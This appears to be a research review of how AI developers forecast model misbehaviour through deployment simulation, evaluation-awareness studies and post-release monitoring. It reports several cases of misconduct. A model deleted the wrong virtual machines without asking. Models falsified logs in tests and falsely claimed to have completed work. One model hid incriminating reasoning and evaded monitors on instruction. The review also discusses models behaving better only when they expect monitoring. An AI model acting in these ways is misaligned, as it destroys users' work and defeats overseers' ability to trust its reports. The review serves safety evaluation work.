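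Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model play the part of the tools. If the agent asks to read a file, this simulator writes what the file system would have returned. They tried it on about 120,000 Codex tasks by OpenAI employees, and gave the simulator four aids:

- the original conversation, so that it can repeat the real result when the new model makes the same request
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands that need no outside access
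- a database of past tool requests and results
- read-only access to network services

In the realism test, a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw two endings of the same conversation, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

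The 49.5% figure shows that this judge could not tell the endings apart, but a stronger one might. The simulator was itself a GPT-5.4 model, and the researchers had tuned its instructions over eight rounds to fool this judge while also improving the judge. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the corresponding figure was 42%, with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol as both the agent and the judge.

Failure rates provide more direct evidence. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks through GPT-5.4, the rates of misaligned behaviour roughly matched the real ones. OpenAI describes the match as "just about, within error bars". This check matters because simulated endings can look realistic and still produce too many or too few failures. It is weaker evidence about a new model that takes a different path through a task, because the original conversation then helps the simulator least and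 new kinds of failure are most likely.

The replays predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's use inside the company. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others, ended their running processes and removed files, possibly including unsaved work.

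### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors cannot sample ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use WildChat, the public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead. They replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of three models. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, a larger error than with recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, they were right 63.9% of the time.

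Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five OpenAI models. Replaying WildChat through GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations were two to three years old and came from models that didn't do this. The forecasts were generally rough, with about 95% falling within a factor of 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 would therefore be compatible with a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. An auditor could use such forecasts to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to check a developer's claim that a rate had fallen by a third.

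The forecasts were much worse for the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps. These include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories, which is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories. If the eight errors average 3.6, the six agentic ones cannot average more than about 4.5. The 37 presumably comes from a different calculation, though forecasts for agentic categories were also significantly worse on a second measure.

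This weakness is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. A collection of recent conversations that involve tools would probably help auditors more than a larger collection of short chats.

Auditors also cannot usually read a model's chain of thought. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper's three-model test, which could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader who sees only a confident answer may be unable to tell that the model's reasoning expressed doubt.

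Public prompts allow comparisons between different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Both tended to rate newer models as better aligned, which would produce much of this agreement even if the methods measured different things.

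The judge may also have favoured models from its own company, as the researchers acknowledge. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order, but o3 is another OpenAI model, so a judge from a different company would be a better check.

### Forecasts that nobody could check

OpenAI also made forecasts by replaying conversations before it released GPT-5.5, but it later reported that it had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates. It said it would make such checks a priority in future. So GPT-5.4 is still the only one of these releases with a published comparison between blind ChatGPT forecasts and real rates.

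The GPT-5.6 card reports a check of the simulation itself, in which OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for disallowed content were consistent with chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were not. These figures measure only how closely the simulation matches the deployment environment, so forecasts for a new model could have larger errors.

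The card mostly forecasts relative changes by comparing a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5. Its predictions include 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 30% fewer false claims of completed work. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of categories, so with about 20 categories, one or two could appear to change by chance.

Absolute forecasts from different cards aren't comparable. The GPT-5.5 card put harassment at about 56 per 100,000 turns, and the GPT-5.6 card forecasts 8.6 for Sol, which is 85% lower. But OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it simulated both models in the same way, so most of the difference probably comes from changes in the simulation or the grading.

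### Fixed conversations and rare catastrophes

Replaying a conversation leaves everything before the last response unchanged, including the old model's replies. Suppose the new model is more likely to tell the tenant that her landlord is a crook. In real use, she might then write an angrier second message, and the model might help her draft a threat. This sequence never occurs in the replay, because it reuses the second message she sent to the old model.

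Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. That is reassuring when successive models behave similarly, but a failure that builds up over a long conversation could still go undetected, particularly if the old model rarely began to fail in that way.

New abilities are harder to test this way, because people cannot have used them in past conversations. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access to it. Replaying more conversations with models that work for only a few minutes would be unlikely to reveal what a model does after many hours.

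The method is also unlikely to detect rare catastrophes. If a disaster occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. An audit that needs ten examples would almost certainly miss it. The announcement gives about 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate the method can measure, and OpenAI says that stress tests and red-teaming remain necessary for anything rarer.

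### The developer's data and graders

Only OpenAI can sample the conversations, run the unreleased model and inspect the real traffic afterwards, so nobody outside the company can repeat the ChatGPT forecasts exactly. Comparing the forecasts with real traffic after release makes them easier to trust, but the same grader is used for both, so agreement between the forecast and observed rates does not show that either is correct.

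A grader's mistakes can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose the true rates are 5 per 100,000 in the simulation and 20 per 100,000 in real use, so the forecast is off by a factor of four. If the grader wrongly flags another 50 responses per 100,000 in both, the recorded rates are 55 and 70, and the forecast appears to be off by a factor of only 1.3. OpenAI says it had validated the graders for earlier system cards, but an outside check on a random sample of responses would be much stronger evidence, especially for the rarest categories.

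Mistakes that affect one model more than another can distort the comparison between them. Before GPT-5.5's release, OpenAI's replays showed increases in overconfident answers and in the model pretending to be human. The company suggested that more false positives for the new model might explain the increases. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, found this possible but argued that a developer without time to investigate such a flaw should assume the worst. This is a sensible rule for release decisions, since otherwise a developer could explain away any forecast it didn't like.

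Relying on the chain of thought to detect misbehaviour may become a greater weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and could sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to. Fewer flags could therefore mean less misbehaviour, less visible misbehaviour, or both.

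The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* finds no convincing evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and cannot rule out that Astra is only pretending to share its developer's aims. The evasion results do not show that it is pretending, because most come from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI could make the halving more convincing by having graders judge both models' actions without reading the chain of thought, and reporting whether the difference remained.

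## Whether the model can tell a test from real use

A test prompt can look realistic to a person and still contain signs that it comes from a test. A model that responds to those signs may fail at a different rate in testing than in use. Replaying real conversations also helps with this problem, which covering more topics cannot solve.

Suppose a tester copies the tenant's question about her deposit word for word but adds an instruction to put the final answer on a separate line so that software can grade it. Every deposit question in the test then includes the instruction, and none in the app does. Overlap fails because the app's contexts for this question never appear in the test.

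How much this distorts the result depends on how the model's answers change. Let a be the share of test prompts that the model treats as tests, and b the share of real prompts that it treats as tests. If the requests are otherwise alike,

test failure rate − real failure rate = (a − b) × (f_test − f_real)

Suppose a model treats 99% of test prompts and 5% of real prompts as tests. If it fails 1% of the time when it treats a prompt as a test and 3% of the time when it treats a prompt as real use, the test gives a failure rate of 1.02% while users see 2.9%. If the model failed equally often in both cases, the test would be accurate even though the model recognised nearly every test prompt.

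Researchers study evaluation awareness by asking a model to classify transcripts as tests or real use, by searching its reasoning for unprompted remarks about testing, and by looking for changes in its behaviour. Only a change in behaviour directly biases a measured failure rate, because a model can classify transcripts well without using that ability while it answers, and can mention a test without answering differently.

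### Asking a model to classify transcripts

Much of this research builds on *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, in which Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked nine leading models whether 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from tests or real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

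Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, including tests from recent system cards. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Scores also depended on how the question was worded. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, so a low score can mean that researchers asked the wrong question.

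Some apparent test awareness is recognition of format. Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, largely track the format of benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) checked models' own classifications of Devbunova's prompts, which combine benchmark and casual formats with both test and real purposes. The best open model scored 0.62 on these prompts, compared with 0.71 for the best one on Needham's chat transcripts. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.68 to 0.51, close to guessing, because it called almost everything in benchmark format a test.

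A model that reacts only to a test's format can still bias the results, because few users write in that format. But the tester can fix this by changing the format, without settling whether the model understands what a test is.

### GPT-5.2 in real use, simulation and tests

Williams and colleagues compared real ChatGPT conversations, simulated ones and traditional evaluations. GPT-5.2 wrote the responses in all three. Separate calls to GPT-5.2 classified each full conversation as a test or real use. Other monitors searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether it misbehaves when given the chance. They also searched for metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight. The table gives the percentage of conversations each measure flagged.

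| Source | Classified as a test | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Scheming tests | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100 | 0 | 29.06 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93 | 0 | 1.46 |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89 | 0 | 0.84 |
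| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51 | 0 | 16.91 |

The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

The 26.8% in the third row comes almost entirely from one of the 15 scheming tests, where GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a test in 43.7% of runs. The rate across the other 14 combined was about 1.8%, and eight of those had no mentions. Yet the detector classified more than 99% of the transcripts from each of the 15 tests as tests. A model's ability to recognise a test when asked is therefore a poor predictor of whether its reasoning will mention one.

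Statements about alignment tests appeared about 21 times in the simulation and 54 times in real use, in samples of roughly 300,000 each. This difference is too large to be due to chance, but both rates are far lower than those in the scheming tests.

These figures come from GPT-5.2 responding to its own traffic. In a forecast for a new model, the older model's replies might look unfamiliar to the new one. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. Replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove this effect. But they compared models from different companies, and successive GPT models may be more alike.

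The GPT-5.4 forecast is somewhat reassuring. It predicted that the model's reasoning would mention being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 2.2, down from 10.3 for GPT-5.2 under the same grader.

### Reasoning about graders and monitors

The term "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), by OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya, uses the term for a broader category than evaluation awareness. A model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it never considers whether it is in a test.

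Metagaming increased during a part of OpenAI's o3 training that came before any safety training and rewarded the model for completing difficult tasks. The share of alignment-test runs in which the model mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. Its ability to tell real transcripts from tests when asked did not improve significantly, so the training seems to have changed how often the model mentioned tests more than how well it could detect them. Metagaming also rose in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

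The rates changed again in the released model, after alignment training. In a test that gave the model a chance to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, where the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI does not know whether the model in the log test began to behave well for better reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

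OpenAI also found metagaming in real traffic, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns and 0.01% of recent internal Codex conversations. If a model behaves well only when it expects monitoring, its failures will be concentrated in the part of P where it doesn't expect monitoring, such as work for customers whose data the company does not keep. A test in which the model expects monitoring would miss those failures, even if the model never recognised that it was being tested.

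### Changing the stated purpose of a request

To measure how presenting a request as a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers can keep the request the same and change only that framing. Small changes in wording also alter a model's answers, so researchers need to know how much difference ordinary rewording makes.

In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) designed a protocol to test whether models respond differently to evaluations and live use. They worded each of 20 requests in two ways and introduced each version as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, and as a standalone request. They collected seven responses to each combination, or 840 per model. If responses differed as much between the two wordings as between the test and live introductions, there would be little reason to attribute the test-live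 difference to evaluation awareness.

The table gives results for OLMo-3-Instruct, in per cent.

| Introduction | Refused | Gave harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 59.3 | 3.6 |
| Live user | 55.0 | 7.1 |
| Standalone request | 47.5 | 6.4 |

The model gave harmful help half as often in the "evaluation" as it did to the "live user" (p = 0.024), but 29 of the 48 harmful responses were to a single request. The other four instruction-tuned models instead refused the "live user" more often, by 7 to 20 percentage points. Most of these differences between models were no longer statistically significant when a second judge graded the responses.

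Burnat and Davidson plan to test whether the introductions make more difference than the rewording, using 480 requests, but have not yet reported results. Their pilot is evidence that an introduction can change behaviour, but the change could still be ordinary prompt sensitivity. The phrase "internal safety evaluation" could also make a model more careful just because it mentions safety.

Nayan and colleagues found a similar problem in a larger experiment with 35 open models and 200 harmful requests. The models complied with 18.0% of the unaltered requests, 13.2% of those with a warning that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% of those with a statement that the situation was real. The two messages had nearly the same effect, so much of the drop may come from any reminder that the answer matters.

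A model may also answer that it is being evaluated after being told that it is deployed. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told models in the system prompt that they were deployed, then asked whether they were in an evaluation. The models still chose "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time. They chose it 13 to 27 percentage points more often with text in the style of an AI researcher than with text in an ordinary user's style. In a separate comparison, versions of models that reason before answering chose "evaluation" 9 to 31 points more often than versions that do not.

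Baek and colleagues call this innate evaluation awareness, but GPT-5 had written the passages for the experiment, so the models that answered "evaluation" were right. The result still matters for experiments that tell the model whether a prompt is a test. If a model treats all the announced tests as tests but also treats 35% of the "real" prompts as tests, the measured difference in behaviour will be 65% of the full effect.

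Evaluation awareness could also make a model look worse in tests than it is in use. Baek and colleagues suggest that models sometimes misbehave in tests to give researchers the interesting result they seem to want, which would be a form of sycophancy. They argue that a model hiding bad intentions would behave well whenever it suspected a test. They acknowledge that this argument assumes such a model would always act on its suspicion.

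### Whether awareness changes behaviour enough to matter

Instead of changing the prompt, researchers can also steer a model by adding a pattern associated with some idea to its internal activations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from stating that it was being tested. In some cases this made the model more likely to misbehave in honeypots, which are invented situations that tempt a model to do something wrong.

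Other experiments suggest that awareness has little effect. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026, cited in Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*) inserted statements of awareness into the reasoning of open models or removed them, with at most small effects on the models' answers. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of detection, behaviour and internal signals across models, and only one of 15 correlations was significant. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that a model's test results are biased.

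Steering results are also hard to interpret. When OpenAI steered o3 towards "evaluation" and towards "deployment", both directions sometimes removed misaligned actions, which makes it difficult to attribute the effect to the model's belief about whether it was being tested.

The evidence so far does not support a general correction for models' awareness of being tested, because the effect differs in size and direction between models and tests. The effects in open models are small, and a change of half a percentage point hardly matters for an ordinary benchmark score. It would matter much more for a failure that a developer expects once in 100,000 responses, because it would be 500 times that rate.

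### Awareness that the reasoning does not mention

A model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK government's AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations when asked afterwards and mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated in 11.0%. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 45.5% and 2.3%. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four fifths.

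This also makes it harder to decide when to trust a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. If a later model mentioned tests less often, the evaluator might assess it even if the results were no more reliable.

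A model's internal activations might reveal that it has recognised a test even when it doesn't say so, but checking a method for detecting this requires examples in which researchers know that the model recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues created such examples by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognised a test and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations using three families of methods, including ten probes, but none worked reliably. They had fitted the methods to the original model, so the extra training may explain some of the failure.

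For the trained model, at least, exam questions were a much stronger cue than harmful requests. It used the sign in 99.7% of its answers to the multiple-choice test MMLU, 14.8% of its answers to real WildChat prompts, and 5.0% of its answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench.

Heidari and colleagues compared an internal signal of awareness with what six open models wrote. The correlation across prompts never exceeded 0.19, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, which left little variation for any signal to predict.

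Two of the three measures in the GPT-5.2 study could also miss silent awareness, because they depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. The detector is less likely to miss it, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one silently. But this assumes that the model answers honestly and that the question brings out its full ability. The detector labelled about 5% of conversations in both the real and simulated sets as tests, but it might still be able to separate the two sets if asked which conversations were simulated.

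### Removing the signs of a test

The evidence is strongest for using prefixes from real conversations, which reduced the share of conversations classified as tests from nearly 100% to about 5%. Evaluators still have to invent prompts for rare and dangerous requests.

Testers can try to remove the cues that mark a prompt as a test, but *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* had limited success doing this with automatic rewriting. Even when rewriting works, the model may retain some information about whether a prompt is a test. Nayan and colleagues found that some rewrites pushed models' accuracy at telling test prompts from real ones below chance, while probes of the models' activations still separated the two with a score above 0.98. The probes may have relied on differences in format or subject, but the model could use those differences too.

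Realistic tools matter most for agents, whose tests were the easiest to recognise in Needham's study. A file system that returns implausible contents can give away a test even if the request looks genuine. But realistic material is not enough if the request looks like a test. The detector classified every SWE-Bench transcript as a test, even though SWE-Bench uses real software problems. Simulated tools are more promising when the tester attaches them to a real user's coding session, as Williams and colleagues did, because the request then has no exam format.

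For a dangerous request that is too rare to sample, a tester could put the same words in the usual test format and at the end of suitable real conversations, then publish both failure rates. A large gap would suggest that the usual test misstates the risk, whether because the model recognized the test or because its responses ordinarily vary with context. If the gap were small, that would be reassuring only if the model, when asked, classified most of the altered conversations as real use.

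## How inputs change after release and how tests are kept current

Prompts copied from real conversations represent only the weeks when people wrote them. After a release, the mix of contexts P can change because different people start using the product, the season changes, the product gains a feature, or people react to the new model.

Developers who see the failure rate rise need a different comparison for each possible cause. To find out whether new users are responsible, they can check whether existing users have changed. To measure a feature's effect, they can give it to a random half of users. To measure how people react to a new model, they need to assign users to the old or new model at random, because otherwise the season and the user base change along with the model.

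### New users, seasons and features

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied new users of Bing Copilot, a Microsoft chatbot, from April to September 2024. They sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from the whole group and also followed 11,905 individual users. Between the first ten days and the last ten, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of the daily samples to 49.2%, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%.

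Individual users' messages became 6–10% more complex, while the change in the whole group was about three times as large. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute the difference to later users who behaved differently from earlier ones. Their sampling method could also contribute, because they identified new users by leaving out anyone active in the first three months of 2024. The group therefore began with no established users, and heavy users then accumulated in it.

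Importance weights can correct for this kind of change because people made both types of request throughout. In a sample from early April, each text-generation prompt would need a weight of about 1.9 for the sample to match late September. Weights can also correct for seasonal changes if the sample contains some seasonal requests. A sample from May would contain few questions about tax returns, so a tester preparing for the filing deadline would do better to add conversations from the previous April.

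Reweighting old conversations can't correct for a new feature. Suppose the tenant's app starts accepting photos, and she sends a picture of the stained carpet. No earlier conversation contains a photo, so no weighting of the old log can represent hers. Williams and colleagues list new applications and third-party tools among the changes that could make past ChatGPT traffic a poor guide. Their replays also left out conversations with attached files, so they would have excluded conversations like hers even after sending photos became popular.

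### When people respond to the model

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats a conversation as two linked processes, in which the model's response depends on the prompts so far and the user's next prompt depends on the responses so far. The two processes together determine which prompts appear at each turn. After seeing a response, a user may rephrase, try a harder task or switch to a different kind. Users may also carry what they learned into later conversations, or use the model less after seeing it make mistakes.

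If people stop using a model for tasks it handles badly, its observed failure rate can fall even though the model hasn't improved. Suppose a model fails on 20% of legal questions, which make up a tenth of its traffic, and on 1% of everything else, so its observed failure rate is 2.9%. If half the legal questions disappear because users have given up, the rate falls to 2.0%.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of predictions that, when acted on, change the outcomes they were meant to predict. They call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

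Suppose 10% of borrowers would default if the bank forecast no risk, and each percentage point of forecast risk adds half a point to the default rate. If the bank forecasts 10%, then 15% default. After retraining on that result, it forecasts 15%, and 17.5% default. The table compares this case with one in which borrowers are more sensitive to the forecast, with both starting from a forecast of 10%.

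| Round | Defaults if each forecast point adds 0.5 | Defaults if each forecast point adds 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 36.4% |
| 3 | 18.8% | 53.7% |
| 4 | 19.4% | 74.4% |

With the weaker response, the default rate approaches 20%. A forecast of 20% then produces a 20% default rate, so retraining no longer changes the model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. With the stronger response, the rate climbs until everyone defaults.

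In their notation, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining chooses

θ_next = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ_current)

They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how fast the loss function's slope can change. With squared error, the bank's loss has γ/β = 1, so retraining converges when ε is 0.5 and can fail to converge when ε is 1.2.

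A stable model is not necessarily the best one. The bank's average squared error is 0.16 at the stable forecast of 20%. If it forecast no risk and charged accordingly, only 10% would default and the error would be 0.10. That forecast would describe the borrowers less accurately, but fewer defaults would make the outcomes easier to predict.

Repeated retraining can also alternate between two models forever. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so successive models predict 1, 0, 1, 0. A safety filter could alternate like this if attackers used a product only when its filter was lax, and the company set the filter each month based on the previous month's attacks. The log from a strict month would contain no attacks, so relaxing the filter would seem justified.

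The convergence theorem does not cover language models, because the loss functions of neural networks generally lack the curvature it requires. It still shows that a developer needs to measure how much the prompts change when the model changes.

### People adapting to a better model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 experiment that measured this for image models. The researchers asked people to reproduce a picture in at least ten attempts, with a cash bonus for the closest matches. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3 without saying which. Their analysis covers 1,893 people, including a third group whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote before they went to DALL-E 3.

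People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those of people using DALL-E 2, and the gap grew with successive attempts. Their images were closer to the target by 0.0164 on a similarity scale, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced 51% of this gain, and the rest came from the change in prompts.

A developer who replayed old prompts through DALL-E 3 before its release would therefore have predicted only about half the improvement. That share is imprecise because the 95% interval for the prompt effect, inferred from its p-value of 0.024, runs from roughly 0.001 to 0.015. The longer prompts did not significantly improve results on DALL-E 2, so people seem to have learned something specific to prompting DALL-E 3.

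GPT-4's hidden rewriting of users' prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage and often added details that made the image less like the target. A product feature can thus cancel much of the benefit of a better model, and a test that sends users' prompts straight to the model would not detect this loss.

The experiment covers one upgrade and one session, with a median length of 22 minutes. Later evidence from text models is mixed and mostly observational:

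- *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The variety of their wording differed significantly between their last sessions with the old model and their first with the new one (p < 0.0001), which suggests that a new model may prompt people to experiment again. These people chose to switch, so something else in their work could have changed at the same time.
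- Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Users had become less likely to spell out the action they wanted, a shift of 14.9 percentage points. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that people now expect the system to infer it.

The second comparison cannot show whether people adapted or different people joined. Most of the change in the Copilot results came from new users, so the possibility that different people joined should be taken seriously here too. But Hicke and Tomlinson tracked people over time without randomly assigning them to models, so their results do not rule out adaptation to new models. An experiment like Jahani and colleagues', with two text models and several weeks of use, would be much better evidence.

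### What a 73% loss rate means

The WildChat comparisons by Seegmiller and Preum come from a framework called LENS. It has 192 settings, each pairing training prompts from one period, user group or region with test prompts from another. The researchers trained each of three base models separately on 27 sets of prompts, producing 81 models.

The comparison over time uses 12 equal parts of the collection, called months. MAUVE similarity between earlier and later prompts averaged 0.54 and fell as the gap between them grew. Similarity between regions averaged only 0.05, though it was 0.54 between California and Tokyo.

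The "73% average loss" in the paper's summary is the share of comparisons that a model lost to one trained on prompts like those in the test. It does not mean that quality fell by 73%, because the judge decided which answer was better but not by how much. A model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose 100% of comparisons.

| Prompts differ by | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% |
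| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The rows behind the average differ widely. Models trained on older prompts lost only 7 percentage points more comparisons than they won, which is weak evidence that a model soon becomes outdated. The results for user groups and regions are surprisingly lopsided, given that the models had the same base and similar amounts of training data. The California and Tokyo models lost 77% of comparisons, although their prompts were about as similar as those in the time comparison. A second judge would help show whether something other than the prompts contributed to these results.

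The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to follow instructions from a few thousand prompts each. A leading commercial model is trained on far more varied data, so its loss rate could be very different. The MAUVE scores are more useful to a tester because they describe the prompts and show how quickly an old sample can stop resembling current prompts.

Even those scores come from an unusual population. According to Hicke and Tomlinson, WildChat users resemble Copilot's most active users, and later parts of an expanded WildChat collection contain huge spikes of automated, templated prompts. A few people sending automated prompts could make two periods look very different even if most people's prompts had not changed.

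### Choosing a sampling window

Williams and colleagues compared how much ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates changed from week to week under one model with how much they changed between successive models. The median week-to-week change was larger than the median change between models, but above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger.

OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in use, so the weekly variation cannot all be attributed to users. Chance also contributes. The GPT-5 sample had 200,000 conversations over almost 14 weeks, or about 14,600 a week. At a rate of 5.6 per 100,000, self-harm failures would average less than one per weekly sample, and the weekly rate would fluctuate even if nothing had changed.

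Which conversations to replay depends on what causes the variation. If users' requests cause it, the sample should come from the most recent weeks, but if system prompts do, older conversations may be fine as long as the replay uses the current system prompt. A developer could distinguish the two causes by replaying conversations from two weeks through the same model with the same system prompt. Any difference beyond chance would then come from the conversations.

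Williams and colleagues used long windows, partly to cover seasonal variation, but later concluded that recent traffic might have been better. A short window can still supply a large sample. A product with millions of daily conversations can provide 200,000 from the past week, and the cost of generating and grading responses usually limits sample size before traffic does. The developer could then add a smaller sample from the same season a year earlier and weight the two separately.

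### Catching changes before and after release

Developers can combine several practices, which differ in what they detect and in who bears the risk while they do so.

| Practice | What it can detect | When | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Failures on current requests | Before release | Nobody sees the new answers, but a second model processes users' messages |
| Staged release | Failures that need live users or tools | During each stage | Users in that stage |
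| A/B test | Effects of the model, including on what people ask | Days to weeks into the test | The group with the new model |
| Refreshed test sample | Changes in what people ask | At the next refresh | All users until then |
| Monitoring by category | Changes in known kinds of failure | After enough responses have been graded | All users of the new model |

In a shadow run, the product sends a copy of each selected request to the new model while the user receives the old model's answer. Deployment simulation works much like a delayed shadow run. A live shadow run includes features launched the same day, but the developer must block or simulate any tool that could send an email or delete a file. Like a replay, a live shadow run cannot show how users would respond to the new model's answers.

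A staged release gives the model to a small group first and then to larger ones. The update that made GPT-4o overly flattering reached everyone within two days, before OpenAI had recognised the problem. By contrast, OpenAI's long-running model failed in new ways during limited internal use, so mainly the company's own staff were exposed to the failures.

In a staged release, the choice of first users affects what can be learned. Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who became heavy users behaved differently from others even in their earliest conversations. Enthusiastic volunteers would therefore be a poor sample of ordinary use, and a random group would be better.

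Enlarging a release stage does not necessarily help the developer detect failures sooner. Suppose a failure occurs once in 200,000 messages, the first stage handles 26 million messages a day, and the developer grades the responses to 100,000 of them each day. The developer would need about six days to have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, and about 780 would have occurred by then. A stage ten times as large would produce about 7,800 failures in the same six days, and detection would be no faster unless the developer also graded more responses.

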